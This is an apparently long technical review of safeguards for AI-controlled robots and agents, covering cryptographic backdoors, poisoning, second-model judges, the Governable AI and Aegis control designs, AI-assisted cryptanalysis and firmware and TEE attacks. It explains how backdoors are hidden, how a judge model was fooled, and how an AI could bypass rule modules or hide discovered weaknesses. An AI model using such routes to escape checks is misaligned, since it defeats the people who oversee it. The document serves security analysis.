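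*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company can later tell a customer which small details of an application to change, such as the last digits of the amount, to get it approved.

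"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two ways to build a backdoor. One works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and uses digital signatures, the same tool that protects the manifest. The trainer adds a part that checks the fine details of the input for a valid signature and changes the answer if it finds one. A tester who can only run the model would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, but someone who reads the weights might notice the added part.

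The other construction hides a backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data but chooses the supposedly random starting numbers in a special way. Telling them from truly random numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the backdoor is undetectable only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. Their proof therefore doesn't establish that the robot's 8-billion-parameter model could hide a backdoor equally well, but it does mean that no inspection method can work for every model, if the cryptographic assumptions hold.

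A user may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it, but each method has a weakness:

- The user can supply the random numbers and demand proof that the training followed the agreed procedure. This costs much more computation, and it does not fit a company that the user hired for its expertise.
- The user can train the model a little further, but the signature-based backdoor can survive this.
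- The user can add random noise to each input. This works only if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and too much noise makes the model useless.

A later paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), is more encouraging about one common kind of attack, in which the attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of the training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender can learn to recognise it too by running the same training on a similar set. Kaneko confirmed this pattern on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

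The defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, which the robot's manufacturer is unlikely to have before an attack. Kaneko's proof also does not cover backdoors planted through the random numbers or written directly into the weights, so it does not contradict the 2022 result.

### A second AI model as the judge

If a small component cannot judge harm and nobody can certify the model in advance, a designer might have another AI model judge it. *Concept and Prototype of an "Asimov Box" for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, 2026) proposes this for robots whose users may try to misuse them. The layout is borrowed from equipment for inspecting nuclear weapons, in which the inspectors and their hosts supply separate parts.

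The robot's language model is on the "black side" and is meant to help the user. Its commands travel over a one-way link to the "red side", where a second model checks only whether they follow the rules. The second model never receives the user's request, so the user cannot prompt it directly. This model can pass the commands to the motors, change them or drop them.

The team demonstrated the idea with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. The user asks it to put a metal cube in a shipping container. The cube may be aluminium or uranium, and the command is the same for both. The checking procedure, KnowDanger, works as follows:

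1. The robot's model proposes a plan.
2. KnowDanger checks the plan. If it is confident that the plan is safe, the robot carries it out.
3. If it is uncertain, it chooses a physical test, such as putting the cube on a scale or holding a Geiger counter near it. It runs a test only if the result is likely enough to change the decision to justify the cost.
4. It checks the plan again with the new measurement.
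5. If the plan is unsafe, or if no test can settle the question, it drops the plan without telling the user.

No fixed list of commands could distinguish the two cubes. A second model can also apply rules written in ordinary language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) found that language models given Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics agreed well with people about which actions were desirable in everyday situations.

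Nobody can prove much about the judge because it is a language model with billions of parameters, whereas anyone can check all four lines of the two-state monitor by hand. The judge also needs its own protected computer, and its weights need the same manifest and start-up checks as the robot's model.

KnowDanger uses one statistical guarantee from a method called KnowNo. The designer collects, say, 99 example instructions whose correct actions are known, and records the model's score for each correct action. The tenth-lowest score becomes the threshold. For a new instruction, the robot considers every action that scores at least this high, and the correct one is among them at least 90% of the time. If only one action qualifies, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help.

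KnowNo's guarantee holds only if new instructions resemble the calibration examples, and a hostile user can choose unusual ones. The guarantee also concerns only whether the robot has understood the user, so a robot that correctly understands a request to ship uranium has met it. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) explains that KnowNo limits the risk of failing at the task but does not verify individual actions.

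In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the safest of 23 models, all from 2025 or earlier, made dangerous plans in nearly one in five of the tasks it could complete. Judging a finished plan may be easier than making one, and newer models may do better. But the language model judge that Sambrook and Sovio tested failed when the attacker gave a document a reassuring name. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that the problem is partly one of principle, because under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters outside a model cannot always recognise harmful prompts and answers, however well designed they are.

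Hiding the user's request from the red side also has a drawback: without the intended destination, the red side cannot detect that the robot is taking the medicine to the wrong station.

Glaser and colleagues show the box in one scenario and do not report how often it stops harmful plans or lets harmless ones through. The evidence so far does not support the claim in Princeton SGS's *The Lab*, the web page of the group behind the box, that it is "a robust defense" against misuse.

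A designer can use such a judge and still keep the rules that a small component can enforce. Schneider showed that monitors placed one after another enforce all of their rules together, and that extra refusals never break a safety property. If the motor controller comes last, the torque limit holds even when the second model approves a bad command or wrongly changes a good one. The second model's mistakes can then cause only harms that the fixed limits do not cover, though it may also stop the robot from doing useful work.

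## Have designs for AI systems been proved or tested?

Two recent proposals combine start-up checks, signed rules and a checking component into complete systems for controlling an AI. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, present a formal proof that their system is secure even against an AI with unlimited intelligence. Mazzocchetti (2026), in *Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems*, reports tests of Aegis, which shuts down an AI agent if anyone tampers with its rules. (It has no connection with AEGIS, the secure boot system of the 1990s.)

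### A rule module between the AI and the machine

Wang and colleagues plan for an AI that wants to cause a catastrophe, knows the source code of every component and can find every flaw. They argue that training cannot guarantee the good behaviour of such an AI, and that people react too slowly to stop it. Their system therefore leaves the AI as it is and limits what its commands can do. Their main example is a self-driving car:

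1. The AI runs on its own computer. Only a second computer, the controller, is connected to the car's sensors, steering and brakes.
2. At start-up, the controller uses a TPM and signature checks to verify its operating system and the rule module, the program that will examine the AI's commands.
3. The rule module verifies the signature on a file of rules and loads it.
4. The AI sends the rule module a command, such as a steering angle.
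5. The rule module compares the command with the rules and the state of the car. It then passes the command on, replaces it or drops it. For example, it may reduce the steering angle to a maximum that depends on the car's speed.

Engineers write the module, and traffic experts write the rules in something close to ordinary language, so a traffic authority could change a limit without editing the code. Two offline computers, one for the module and one for the rules, produce the signatures and are otherwise switched off. The private keys never leave the chips in USB tokens that the signers carry.

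The best argument for this design is that the AI can send very little. If a command consists of a steering angle and a speed, each a 16-bit number, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible commands. A test program that tries 10 million a second can check the module's answer to each one in about seven minutes, and the AI cannot send any other command, however intelligent it is. That test covers only one state of the car. If the state takes up another 32 bits, testing every command in every state would take about 58,000 years, so the engineers would need a mathematical proof about the code instead. Wang and colleagues make such a proof easier by banning recursion and randomness from the rules.

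They make three assumptions:

- The AI and the machine it controls run on physically separate devices.
- The AI attacks only through software and networks, never physically.
- People can write rules that, if fully enforced, keep the machine from threatening society. The rules need to cover only current and near-future risks, because people can update them.

The third assumption leaves out the difficulty of turning "do not harm anyone" into something a small component can check. Its formal version also requires the rules to produce an acceptable command in every possible state of the car, but a car already sliding on ice towards a pedestrian may have no acceptable command left. Dropping a command can also be unsafe, because it can leave the car with nobody steering, and at 100 km/h a car travels about 28 metres in a second.

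### Nine ways to attack it

Wang and colleagues list nine attack paths and explain how the design blocks each one.

| Attack path | Their answer | What the answer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| P1: Bugs in the rule module | Exhaustive tests and formal verification | A small, simple module |
| P2: Inadequate rules | Expert bodies write them | The third assumption |
| P3: The AI reaches the motors directly | The operating system admits only the rule module | An intact operating system |
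| P4: An altered rule module | A signature check before loading | An intact trusted platform (the TPM and its software) |
| P5: An altered operating system | The TPM and the start-up checks | An intact trusted platform, and no break-in after start-up |
| P6: A compromised trusted platform | The platform protects itself | The second assumption |
| P7: An altered signing program | The same start-up checks on the offline computers | An intact trusted platform there |
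| P8: Altered rules | A signature check when the module loads them | An intact module, signing program and keys |
| P9: A leaked private key | The key never leaves its chip | The second assumption |

The answer to P5 is the weakest. According to Wang and colleagues, a TPM ensures that the operating system runs as intended. But the start-up checks end before the AI sends its first message, so they cannot detect a later break-in. The controller has to read the AI's messages, so the AI can send malformed ones to look for a bug in the code that receives them. The prototype runs Linux, which has millions of lines of code, and an AI that can find every flaw would probably find one there.

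The answer to P1 has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues suggest building the rule module from existing rule engines such as Drools, CLIPS or Prolog. These general-purpose systems are much larger than the restricted module described in the paper, and Prolog programs depend on recursion, which Wang and colleagues ban. Years of industrial use are good evidence that ordinary faults are rare, but attackers look for inputs that ordinary use never produces.

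### What the proof proves

The proof starts from three axioms about cryptography. Each public key has exactly one private key. Verifying a signature with the matching public key gives back exactly what the signer signed. And two files have the same hash only if they are the same file:

hash(x) = hash(y) if and only if x = y

Write M for the genuine rule module and m for the one the controller has loaded, q for the approved rules and r for the loaded ones, c for a command and s for the state of the car. The nine steps of the proof then come down to five:

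1. By the axioms, a signature check succeeds only if the loaded file is the signed file and the keys match.
2. The check on the module succeeded, so m = M.
3. The check on the rules succeeded, so r = q.
4. The genuine module corrects every command according to its rules, so m(c, r, s) = M(c, q, s) = rectify(c, q, s).
5. By the third assumption, rectify(c, q, s) is always an acceptable command.

Step 4 assumes that the module has no bugs, and step 5 assumes that the rules are good. The cryptography supports only steps 1 to 3, which establish that the controller loaded the signed files. Any sound secure boot system provides the same guarantee.

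The proof has no symbol for time or the operating system. It assumes that the module the controller loaded is the one that checks every later command. If the AI changes the module in memory after start-up, the program checking commands is no longer m, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also assumes that s is the true state of the car, so it does not cover cases where a faulty sensor wrongly reports an empty road.

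The axiom about hashes is mathematically false. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, while there are 2²⁶⁴ different files of 33 bytes, so on average 256 of those files share each hash. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that collisions are possible but consider them unlikely enough to ignore. This is reasonable if the attacker has limited computing power, but an attacker with unlimited computing power could find a collision by trying files. The first axiom has a similar problem, because if only one private key matches the public key, an attacker who could try every candidate would recognise the right one.

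Also, none of the axioms rules out forgery. The proof assumes that the signature the controller checks came from signing the genuine file.

Cryptographers usually avoid these problems by limiting the attacker's computing power and accepting a tiny chance of failure. Suppose the controller accepts a file that nobody signed. Either that file has the same hash as a signed one, or the attacker has forged a signature on a new hash. Therefore:

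P(controller accepts an unsigned file) ≤ P(attacker finds a collision) + P(attacker forges a signature)

With SHA-256, an attacker who computes Q hashes by brute force finds a collision with a probability of about Q² ÷ 2²⁵⁷. For Q = 2⁸⁰ (more than a trillion trillion hashes), the probability is 2⁻⁹⁷. This is a strong guarantee at the time of loading. The second term, the probability that an attacker forges a signature, has no such formula because nobody has proved that forgery is hard. The evidence that it is hard is that decades of attempts to find a fast method have failed.

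### What the prototype showed

Wang and colleagues built the rule module and tested it with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model had to plan a route across a grid with some squares blocked. They generated ten random maps of each size and tested them ten times.

| Size of map | Success, model alone | Success, model with rule module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
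| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

With the module, GPT-4o-mini got another try whenever it proposed a forbidden step, as many times as necessary. A program that chose every step at random would also reach 100% if a route existed, because the module would keep it out of blocked squares and it would eventually arrive at the destination. The experiment shows that a simple checker can make an unreliable planner follow an easily stated rule. It has little bearing on security because it included no attempts by GPT-4o-mini to bypass the module.

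In another test, the researchers altered the module and the rule file on disk. Linux has a feature that blocks access to files without a valid signature, and it blocked both. The test covered changes on disk, where start-up checks are strongest, but not changes to the memory of a running system.

In the last test, a "malicious AI" program tried to open the device file that controls the motors. The kernel blocked it because its process number did not match the rule module's. Wang and colleagues say this works even against a program with administrator rights. But their published code recognises the device file only by its name, so a program with those rights could get past the check by creating a second file with a different name for the same device. The attacking program also ran on the controller itself. The first assumption is that the AI never runs there, so the proof does not apply to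 an AI that has already broken into the controller.

The robot's manufacturer could still use the basic design with a much smaller controller. The motor controller already enforces the speed limit with a few lines of firmware and no general-purpose operating system, which removes most of the weakness in P5.

### Aegis

Aegis applies similar ideas to AI agents that write text, call tools and send data. At first start, it binds three things together: the identity of the hardware, a signed policy and the public key of the system's founder. None of the agent's processes can run until this check succeeds, so nobody can swap the policy or move the agent to another machine unnoticed. After that, every action has to leave through a single gate:

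1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A checker compares the action with the policy and estimates how uncertain the result is.
3. If the action complies and the uncertainty is low enough, the gate releases it. Otherwise the gate locks the system and issues a signed shutdown certificate.
4. For each action, the system adds a zero-knowledge proof to a log. Such a proof convinces an outsider that a computer ran a certain check and got a certain result, without revealing the data.

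A quorum of validators must approve any change to the policy, which then needs a new signature and a new start-up binding. In the tested version, three of the five validators must agree, and all five are AI agents.

Aegis's strongest feature is that it fails closed. Many filters for AI output let an action through if they crash, while Aegis is designed to stop. A zero-knowledge proof also gives an auditor better evidence than an ordinary log entry, though it cannot prove that the policy was good or that the data given to the checker was true.

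In the tamper test, Mazzocchetti changed the stored hash of the policy while the system was running. The checker found the mismatch, the proof failed and the system shut down. Over 100 trials, verification took a median of 238 milliseconds. A robot that sends 100 motor commands a second would send about 24 in that time unless the gate held them back.

This test shows that the software compares the hashes, that a mismatch leads to a shutdown, and how long the process takes. Any correct comparison of two hashes would pass all 100 trials, so repeating the test provides evidence about speed but very little about security. A real attacker has no reason to change only the hash. The attacker who raised the robot's speed limit in memory at 9:00 did not touch the rule file, so its hash still matched. An attacker could also alter the comparison itself or find a way for actions to bypass the gate.

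Mazzocchetti assumes that attackers may have access to memory, files and connections. An attacker who can write to the checker's memory can make it approve anything. Detecting this takes hardware the attacker cannot reach, and Mazzocchetti leaves such hardware-rooted attestation to future work. For now, the binding at first start can identify the machine but cannot show a remote party that the checker is still intact.

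A second experiment compared an agent under Aegis with an ungoverned one on matched tasks, with 10,000 decisions in each of five runs.

| Measure | With Aegis | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes within policy | 98.2% | 65.7% |
| Episodes in which the gate blocked an action | 12.3% | 0% |
| Episodes needed to recover after a disturbance | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| Median added delay per action | 9.4 ms | none |

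The gate blocked an action in 12.3% of episodes, so even if every block was correct, blocking accounts for at most 12.3 of the 32.5 percentage points of difference. The other 20 or so must have another cause, most likely that the two agents themselves differed, since the ungoverned one was "stateless", meaning it had no memory of earlier steps. A fairer test would run the same agent with the gate on and off.

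The remaining 1.8% is also hard to reconcile with the claims for the design. Mazzocchetti writes that a proof shows the system "could not have acted unethically even if it wanted to". If every action had passed through a gate that enforced the policy perfectly, all of them would have been within policy. Either the gate let through actions it should have blocked, or the researcher scored the episodes by a different standard from the gate's. The published procedure also shuts the system down after any failed check, but the tested agent kept running despite having hundreds of actions blocked, so the tested version must have handled ordinary refusals less strictly.

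Mazzocchetti acknowledges that these tests were internal and need independent replication. The source code is not public, and the tests did not use a standard external benchmark or cover hostile prompts comprehensively. Mazzocchetti also founded the company behind Aegis and owns the rights to it. The numbers may still be correct, but people outside the company cannot easily check them.

### Does cryptography hold against any intelligence?

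Both designs depend on signatures that an AI cannot forge. Wang and colleagues argue that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key. They calculate that finding a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years if each of the world's 8 billion people contributed a 128-core processor.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to secret keys in ciphers with no known shortcut. Signatures work differently, because the public key contains enough information to calculate the private one. In RSA, a widely used signature method, the public key contains a large number n, and the private key follows easily from its two prime factors:

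n = p × q

The security of RSA depends on how long it takes to find the primes p and q, and there are much faster methods than trying every possibility. RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, is the product of two primes of about 448 bits each. Trying every 448-bit number would take 2⁴⁴⁷ attempts, far more than the search that Wang and colleagues describe. In September 2026, Stephen Weis used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the adapted software factored RSA-896 in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years. This was the second factoring record in 16 days, but *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that ordinary computers still cannot factor 2,048-bit keys.

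AI has also helped improve attacks. In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit RSA keys, and to factor the keys themselves, with less computation. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that the computation needed fell by a factor of 3.5 and that one forgery takes about four billion requests.

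If each request needs one operation by the device that holds the private key, the threat depends on how fast that device is. A TPM that takes 0.35 seconds per signature, as in Sambrook and Sovio's tests, would need about 44 years to answer four billion requests. A signing server that handles 10,000 a second would need less than five days. The offline signing computers in Governable AI would resist this attack well because they are switched off most of the time. They offer no protection against factoring, because an attacker needs only the public key for that, and every robot in the fleet contains a copy.

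Newer methods can fail too. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, had reached the third round of a NIST selection process. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find a much faster attack on HAWK. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours, and that experts had already reviewed the scheme for two years. For the smallest test version, the attack reduced the work needed to recover a private key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme, which no product was relying on.

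In December 2026, the concern spread to cryptography already in use. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid. Anthropic had separately announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption standards that week, which independent cryptographers judged impractical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

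Wang and colleagues say that their guarantees hold only while the cryptographic assumptions do. The guarantees therefore still depend on the AI's intelligence, because an intelligent AI can discover that a problem assumed to be hard is easier than people believed. The AI in their threat model would keep such a discovery secret and use it.

A large enough quantum computer could also undermine the guarantees of Wang and colleagues, which depend on factoring, discrete logarithm and elliptic-curve problems being hard to solve. Experts once thought that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take tens of millions of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Physics World reports that the latest estimate is 10,000.

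### Algorithms that nobody can update

Unlike a website, the warehouse robot cannot switch completely to a new signature algorithm with a software update, because the code fixed in its silicon determines which algorithm checks the bootloader. If the robot stays in service for 15 years, that algorithm has to stay secure the whole time.

Updating the later stages does not solve the problem. Suppose the manufacturer sends the robot new software that checks the manifest with a post-quantum algorithm. An attacker who can forge the old kind of signature can still install a false bootloader that can skip every newer check. Only changing the first check would help, but that check is built into the silicon and cannot be changed.

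On 2 December the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, told operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA and two other agencies also said the AI companies' discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". Firmware signing and hardware roots of trust are among the NSA's top priorities, according to Ishikiriyama (2026), in *The NSA Urges Faster PQC Migration*, published by wolfSSL, which sells software for this purpose. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, judges readiness by the ability to change algorithms rather than by faith in any one of them. But a root of trust is hard to change by design, because whatever lets the manufacturer replace the first check might also let an attacker replace it.

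The maker of a new chip can prepare for a broken algorithm by having the start-up code require two signatures of different kinds, so that an attacker has to break both algorithms. Caliptra's manifests already include both conventional and post-quantum keys. A manufacturer who had chosen HAWK as the second algorithm would have lost the extra protection in July 2026, but the robots would have been as secure as with the first algorithm alone.

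Another option is a signature that depends only on a hash function, which the manifest needs anyway. The simplest kind works as follows:

1. For each of the 256 bits in a file's hash, the manufacturer generates two secret random numbers of 32 bytes, one for 0 and one for 1.
2. It hashes all 512 numbers and stores a single hash of the results in the chip. This is the public key.
3. To sign a file, it reveals one number for each bit of the file's hash, and adds the hashes of the numbers that stay secret.
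4. The robot hashes the revealed numbers, combines them with the other hashes, and compares the result with the stored public key.

The signature takes up about 16 kB, and each key can sign only one file. A second signature would reveal more of the secret numbers, and an attacker could combine the two sets to sign a different file. The manufacturer can join 1,024 such keys in a hash tree, like the one for the model's weights, and store only the top hash in the chip. Each signature then needs ten more hashes, or 320 bytes. The tree provides enough keys for 1,024 releases, as long as the manufacturer never reuses one, even after restoring its signing computer from a backup.

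Robots already in warehouses have fewer options. If their fixed code supports only an algorithm that has become unsafe, the manufacturer can replace the circuit board. On some designs, the manufacturer could instead add a chip like Titan that checks the firmware with a newer algorithm.

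## Which software attacks get past the checks?

Attackers can usually get past the checks without breaking a signature algorithm. They can run approved software that has a bug, exploit a mistake in the code that checks signatures, access memory that the processor should protect, or pass off one machine's genuine report as another's. Criminals and researchers have used all four methods against real products since 2022, and several attacks in 2026 involved the kind of hardware that runs AI models.

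### Approved software with a flaw

A bootkit is malware that runs before the operating system and can switch off its defences before they start. Criminals sold one called BlackLotus from 2022 for about $5,000. In March 2023 the security company ESET reported that BlackLotus could defeat Secure Boot on a fully updated Windows 11 PC, which no bootkit found in use had done before.

The BlackLotus malware gets past the signature check by installing an old copy of Microsoft's Windows boot manager, which has a valid signature and a known bug. The PC's firmware verifies the signature and runs the file, and the malware then uses the bug to take control. An attacker needs administrator rights or physical access to install BlackLotus, so its use is to keep control below the operating system after a restart rather than to break into a PC.

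Microsoft had fixed the bug in January 2022, but the fix didn't protect anyone from BlackLotus because PCs still accepted the old version of the boot manager. A rollback counter like the one in Arm's design would have blocked the old version, but PC firmware uses one list of approved certificates and another of forbidden certificates and hashes. Revoking a boot manager requires adding it to the forbidden list on every PC.

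Blocking vulnerable boot software is slow, partly because the list of blocked files and certificates usually has to fit into about 32 kB of flash memory. After a 2020 flaw in GRUB, a common Linux bootloader, the industry blocked about 150 files and three certificates at once, which took up roughly a third of the space.

Installation discs, backups and recovery drives also contain old boot managers, and they stop working once a PC forbids those boot managers. Microsoft therefore left its BlackLotus revocation off by default when it released it in May 2023, and administrators had to apply it in stages. The complete remedy is to forbid the 2011 certificate used to sign all the old boot managers, which takes only one entry in the revocation list. But a PC will not start if it forbids this certificate before it has a boot manager signed under the newer 2023 certificate.

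Tittel (2026), in *Revoking P16 CA-2011 Breaks Secure Boot Stalemate*, describes this last step on one laptop in November 2026. Revoking the certificate ended the "stalemate", but the laptop still fails a final check, and Tittel says it always will.

Microsoft's 2011 certificates also expired in 2026, after 15 years. The certificate that authorises changes to the lists expired first, on 24 June, according to Space Daily's *In 2011, Microsoft signed the Secure Boot certificates* (2026). The others had expired by 24 October, according to Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026).

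PCs without the replacement certificates still start, as Windows Forum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026) explains. The firmware does not reject a boot manager just because its certificate has expired. But these PCs no longer receive fixes for the boot manager or new entries for the forbidden list. Unless their owners revoked the old boot manager earlier, they will still accept the one that BlackLotus uses, and Microsoft cannot block the next vulnerable one on them.

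The warehouse robot's manufacturer can avoid most of this trouble because it decides which bootloaders its robots will need. It can raise a version counter to block older bootloaders without disabling anyone's recovery disc.

### Checks that accept the wrong file

BlackLotus passed a check that worked as intended. In other cases the check itself was faulty.

Every PC with Secure Boot stores a platform key, and whoever holds the private half can change which certificates the PC accepts. AMI, which supplies firmware to PC makers, gave them sample keys with labels such as "DO NOT TRUST" and expected them to substitute their own, but some never did. In July 2024 the security company Binarly reported that the private half of one of these sample keys had appeared in a public code repository, in a file protected by a four-character password.

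Binarly called the problem PKfail and found untrustworthy keys in hundreds of models, including ones from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro, with firmware dating from 2012 to 2024. An attacker with administrator rights on such a machine could approve their own certificate and sign a bootkit with it. Manufacturers can fix a machine with a firmware update that installs a new platform key. Machines that no longer get updates remain vulnerable unless their owners replace the key.

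A flaw called EntrySign affected the processor itself. AMD distributes signed patches for its microcode, the code inside a processor that determines how it carries out complex instructions. In early 2025, researchers at Google showed that they could make AMD processors accept patches of their own. This worked because AMD had used the wrong kind of function to hash the patch before checking the signature, although the signature algorithm was sound.

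AMD had used a message authentication code, which resists forgery only by people who don't know its key. Anyone with the key can work backwards to construct a second file that gives the same result. Every affected processor contained the key, which AMD had taken from an example in a NIST publication. Wang and colleagues' proof for Governable AI assumes that two files with the same hash are the same file, but an attacker could make that assumption false on these processors.

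An attacker needs kernel-level administrator rights to load a false patch, and the patch disappears when the power goes off. The flaw affected AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors, and AMD later added Zen 5. AMD fixed it with updates that use a proper hash function. It also updated its attestation firmware so that cloud customers can check whether a server has the fix. Servers without the update are still vulnerable.

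The third faulty check was in a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on a server's motherboard. Administrators use it to restart the server or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main processor is off. Researchers at NVIDIA found that Supermicro's controllers could accept altered firmware, and Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025. That September, Binarly showed that the fix was incomplete and reported a second flaw with a similar effect.

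Supermicro's checking code took the list of regions to hash from the uploaded firmware file. An attacker with administrator access to the controller could change the list so that the check covered genuine content while the controller ran something else, much like Yee's double-entry disk controller. Supermicro released new firmware and said it knew of no attacks.

That access may not be hard to get. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen further flaws in August 2026, in controllers from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. runZero's scans found 86,000 controllers that anyone on the internet could reach. *Lights Out*, by runZero's todb (2026), says some of the flaws let an attacker skip the login or gain higher privileges. An attacker could use such a flaw to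 get into a controller, then exploit a faulty signature check to keep that access.

### Protected memory that the host can change

Even if every signature check works, a cloud customer has to trust the company that owns the server, unless the hardware keeps the owner out. AMD's SEV-SNP, a trusted execution environment for servers, is meant to do this. It encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a complete simulated computer) and controls access to it, so that the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, cannot read or change its contents.

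Researchers published at least six attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026. All assume an attacker who controls the host server's privileged software, the kind of attacker SEV-SNP is meant to keep out.

*Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, describes one of the most complete software attacks that get past the checks. At start-up, a security processor on the AMD chip fills in a table that lists the owner of every page of memory and the access that owner has. The team diverted these writes to its own graphics card. Start-up passed the security processor's checks and finished without errors, but part of the real table remained blank, including the entry that protects the table itself.

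The host could then rewrite the permissions. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team switched on debugging for a virtual machine that forbade it, then used the security processor's debug commands to read and write the virtual machine's memory. In a second test, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, and the security processor signed a report describing the harmless software.

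The method worked in all 1,000 attempts, which the team ran on a single Zen 5 chip, an EPYC 9135. This is good evidence that the attack is reliable on that chip, but it is no direct evidence about other chip models. The team considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no test machines of those generations whose start-up firmware it could change. The attacker must control both the start-up firmware and the hypervisor, and needs a device such as a graphics card.

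A separate chip that verifies the start-up firmware, such as Titan, should prevent an intruder from changing that firmware. It does not protect the customer from a dishonest operator who decides which firmware the chip accepts.

StackWarp breaks a virtual machine's isolation while the machine is running. A program tracks its current tasks on a stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks its place. *StackWarp* (2026) shows how the host can change this pointer inside a protected virtual machine, even though the host cannot write to the machine's memory. The program then continues with the wrong data or jumps to the wrong place. An attacker with privileged control of the host can use this to run malicious code inside the virtual machine (The Hacker News, *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs*, 2026).

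Kovacs (2026) reports in *New ‘StackWarp’ Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors* that StackWarp affects every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD released microcode for its EPYC server processors in 2025, before the researchers from Germany's CISPA centre published their work.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde describe three more attacks on the same protection in *FABRICKED* (2026), *Staleus* (2026) and *BreakFAST* (2026). A sixth attack, *SKYFALL*, lets the host read secrets but not change anything.

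| Attack | What goes wrong | What the host gains |
|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | The host can move the stack pointer | Its own code runs inside the virtual machine |
| Fabricked | The chip's internal network sends start-up messages to the wrong place | Read and write access, and false reports |
| BreakFAST | An undocumented device opens the chip's internal control network | Debug access and false reports |
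| Staleus | The security processor and the main cores see different contents in the same memory | Read and write access inside a fully attested machine |
| Mior | A graphics card stands in for memory during start-up | Read and write access, and false reports |
| Skyfall | Part of a virtual machine's saved state stays in a cache after a failed start | Register values, including a disk-encryption key |

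Fabricked and Mior both misdirect the security processor during start-up, but Mior is a separate flaw that the fix for Fabricked does not remove. AMD lists security-processor firmware for Mior dated 12 August 2026. It planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Cloud companies then have to get the updates from the server makers and install them, so many servers are probably still exposed.

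Several of the attacks on AMD's protection come from one research group that has studied AMD closely, so the number of attacks doesn't show that it is worse than Intel's TDX. TDX has problems too. For example, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can forge TDX reports by attaching a device to the memory bus.

These flaws affect AI systems because NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on a protected virtual machine on the CPU, based on TDX or AMD's technology, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). In a design NVIDIA describes for running confidential models, an attestation service checks the hardware's report before releasing the key that decrypts a model. Someone who can forge the report could therefore obtain the key and the weights.

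False reports would also undermine rules enforced inside a TEE. Sharma lists SEV-SNP as one environment that could hold the grammar that limits an AI agent's actions. A host with Mior's abilities could rewrite that grammar in memory to raise the maximum drug dose and still supply a report that the approved version is loaded.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

The attacks on AMD's protection require control of the host, but GPUThor requires only permission to run an ordinary program on a GPU, which a customer sharing the card would have.

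GPUThor is a Rowhammer attack. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in rows packed closely together. If a program activates one row often enough, the disturbance can change bits in the row beside it, even if the program has no permission to write there. Memory makers added a defence that refreshes rows under attack, but GPUThor gets around this defence by varying how often it activates different rows.

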